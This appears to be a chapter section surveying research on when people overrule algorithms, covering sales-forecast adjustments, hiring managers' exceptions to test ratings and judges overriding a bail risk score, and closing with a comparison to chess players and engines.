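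Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. The 2007 article describes the companies as a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average at every company except the retailer, cutting the mean percentage error by 3.6 points.

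Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think that managers make large changes only when they have good information, because a big mistake would attract attention. They suspect that forecasters make many small changes merely to show that they are still doing their job.

Lowering a forecast improved it much more often than raising it did. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism about promotions and price cuts. If those companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points instead of 3.6.

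Part of that difference may come from how error is measured. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of zero has an error of 100 per cent, but a forecast of 400 has an error of 300 per cent. A few very large upward adjustments can therefore dominate the average. Counting the adjustments made in the wrong direction avoids this problem, and that count also suggests optimism.

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the mean error from 32 to 65 per cent. But what the staff called a forecast was often a stock level that demand was unlikely to exceed, chosen so that the shops wouldn't run out. Comparing these adjustments with actual sales makes them look worse than they were, though the retailer had never checked whether they led to sensible stock levels.

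Later evidence is less encouraging for the typical product. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the program lacked, and forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

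### Decisions with an unseen alternative

For most decisions, we see only the outcome of the option chosen, so researchers who study hiring and bail have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. An employer never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, and a judge never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have returned to court. A chess player can at least go back to the position and have engines play out the other move.

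In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long hires stayed, because the firms had paid to train them and half left within about three months. Introducing the test increased the average stay by about a quarter.

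Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with those applicants and that number of hires. Suppose that ten greens and five yellows apply, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, so there are seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows and no greens would have made 40, so the exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5 per cent. The average in the study was 22 per cent.

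Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, was associated with stays about 6 per cent shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether workers hired as exceptions got more done despite shorter stays, but they found no evidence that exceptions raised hourly output among the quarter of hires with that data.

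The researchers looked at applicants whom managers had passed over but the same firms hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer than those reds. Greens also stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because managers did eventually choose these applicants, who may have been better than those they never hired.

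The data also don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the study counts exceptions that the manager never chose to make. The results held in groups with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain them. Still, the study compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so a manager who made one or two well-founded exceptions could have made better hires than the test recommended.

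*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. It recommended detaining the riskiest 16 per cent and releasing the rest. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

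A judge might override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people, which doesn't make her worse at assessing risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 of 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 85 with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct.

Some of those 85 were in jail, so the researchers relied on the court's more or less random assignment of judges to cases within each shift. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants. The misconduct rate among people released by a very lenient judge is close to the rate that releasing everybody would produce. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for defendants below different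 risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each judge's release rate.

The judges did worse than the algorithm by an average of 2.4 percentage points, when the overall misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Releasing everyone would have produced a misconduct rate of about 14.7 per cent, lower than the rate among the people the judges picked. (The total amount of misconduct would still have risen, because more people would have been free.)

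The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, though the standard error is about six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20 per cent. The differences between judges weren't just luck, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

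These estimates depend on the extended line. Without it, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, because the jailed defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly. A more cautious version extended the line only to the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. It still put the share at 87 per cent or more.

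An experiment can avoid much of this estimation by letting overrides take effect in some cases and not in others. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car spare-parts retailer to study how merchants' freedom to overrule a data-driven tool affected profits. Profit is also a better measure than forecast accuracy when running out of stock costs more than overstocking.

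### Why people overruled the machine

People in these studies may have overridden the machine because they had private information or a goal that the machine lacked, because conditions had changed, or because they made a mistake. These reasons overlap, and researchers can rarely tell from the data which one led to a particular override.

Private information best explains why some judges beat the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from those factors alone. The judges who beat the algorithm also did better than this model, while the weaker judges did worse, which suggests that whatever else the better judges took into account was helping.

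In a survey, the better judges put more weight than the weaker ones on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that also listed the charges and any special concerns, so the algorithm's designers could have included some of the information that only the judges were using.

Medical evidence is mixed on whether experts' private information justifies overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Abaluck and colleagues looked at patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the treatment guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than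 other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Both studies concern written guidelines, which are usually much cruder than a modern AI.

A 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues tested how seeing an algorithm's predictions affected professional radiologists' decisions. On average, the predictions made them more likely to reach a correct decision only when they also had contextual information. This shows when the algorithm helped the radiologists, but to tell whether their overrides helped, we would also need to compare radiologists using the algorithm with the algorithm alone.

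The retailer's forecasters wanted to avoid empty shelves, a goal the program lacked. Judges may have other goals too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. The timing suggests that the judges were responding more to public scrutiny than to new information about defendants.

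Different goals don't seem to explain the main bail result, however. The algorithm still did better than about nine judges in ten when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the others weren't sacrificing accuracy for fairness. In hiring, managers may prefer applicants who share their interests, but the firm has no reason to let that preference override the test.

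A formula learns from old cases, so changed conditions are a natural reason to distrust it. Forecasters at one company never used sales figures more than three years old because they thought the trends had been different then. Fildes and Goodwin saw no evidence that anyone had tested this, and common forecasting methods already adapt to changing trends. The bail court faced a clearer change in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews that were part of its procedure. The court temporarily stopped using the algorithm. The study's data end at that point, so they don't show whether judges would have handled the change better than the algorithm.

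Much of the rest is plain error. After hearing a case about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct. Sales forecasters found explanations for random movements in their graphs. A product's place on a meeting's agenda shouldn't affect what managers know about it, but a consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

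### What carries over from chess?

The argument about averages also applies outside chess. A person who overrides a better machine has to choose the exceptions well, and most of the judges and many of the hiring managers apparently didn't. The forecasters at three companies improved on the program, but it often had no information about upcoming promotions, so it was not clearly the better forecaster in those cases.

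The gap between person and machine is smaller in bail decisions than in chess. The bail algorithm only adds up points for things like age and previous arrests, and a judge could do the sum by hand. By the reasoning in the worked chess example, a judge should need much less evidence than a chess player to justify an override. Most judges still got worse results when they overrode the algorithm. Overrides can therefore do harm even when the machine isn't superhuman, if people make them often and for poor reasons.

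A chess player and an engine see the same board, but outside chess a person may know facts that the program lacks. A manager who learns that a customer has cancelled a large order should change the program's forecast, however good the program is. If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the company can add it to the program's data so that the manager no longer needs to override the forecast. This is easier than teaching an engine to recognise a new kind of fortress, because the fact is already known and only has to be recorded.

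Learning when to override is also harder outside chess. A player can test an idea on the engine before making the move, and analyse the game afterwards. A judge who wrongly jails someone gets no sign of the mistake. Forecasters find out when they were wrong, but they may not learn from it. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers studied did so effectively.

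In Yudkowsky's terms, the bail algorithm seems to be efficient relative to most of the judges but not all. A court would like to let only the better judges override the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for that. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict who would do well. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and it made a judge less likely to be among the better ones.
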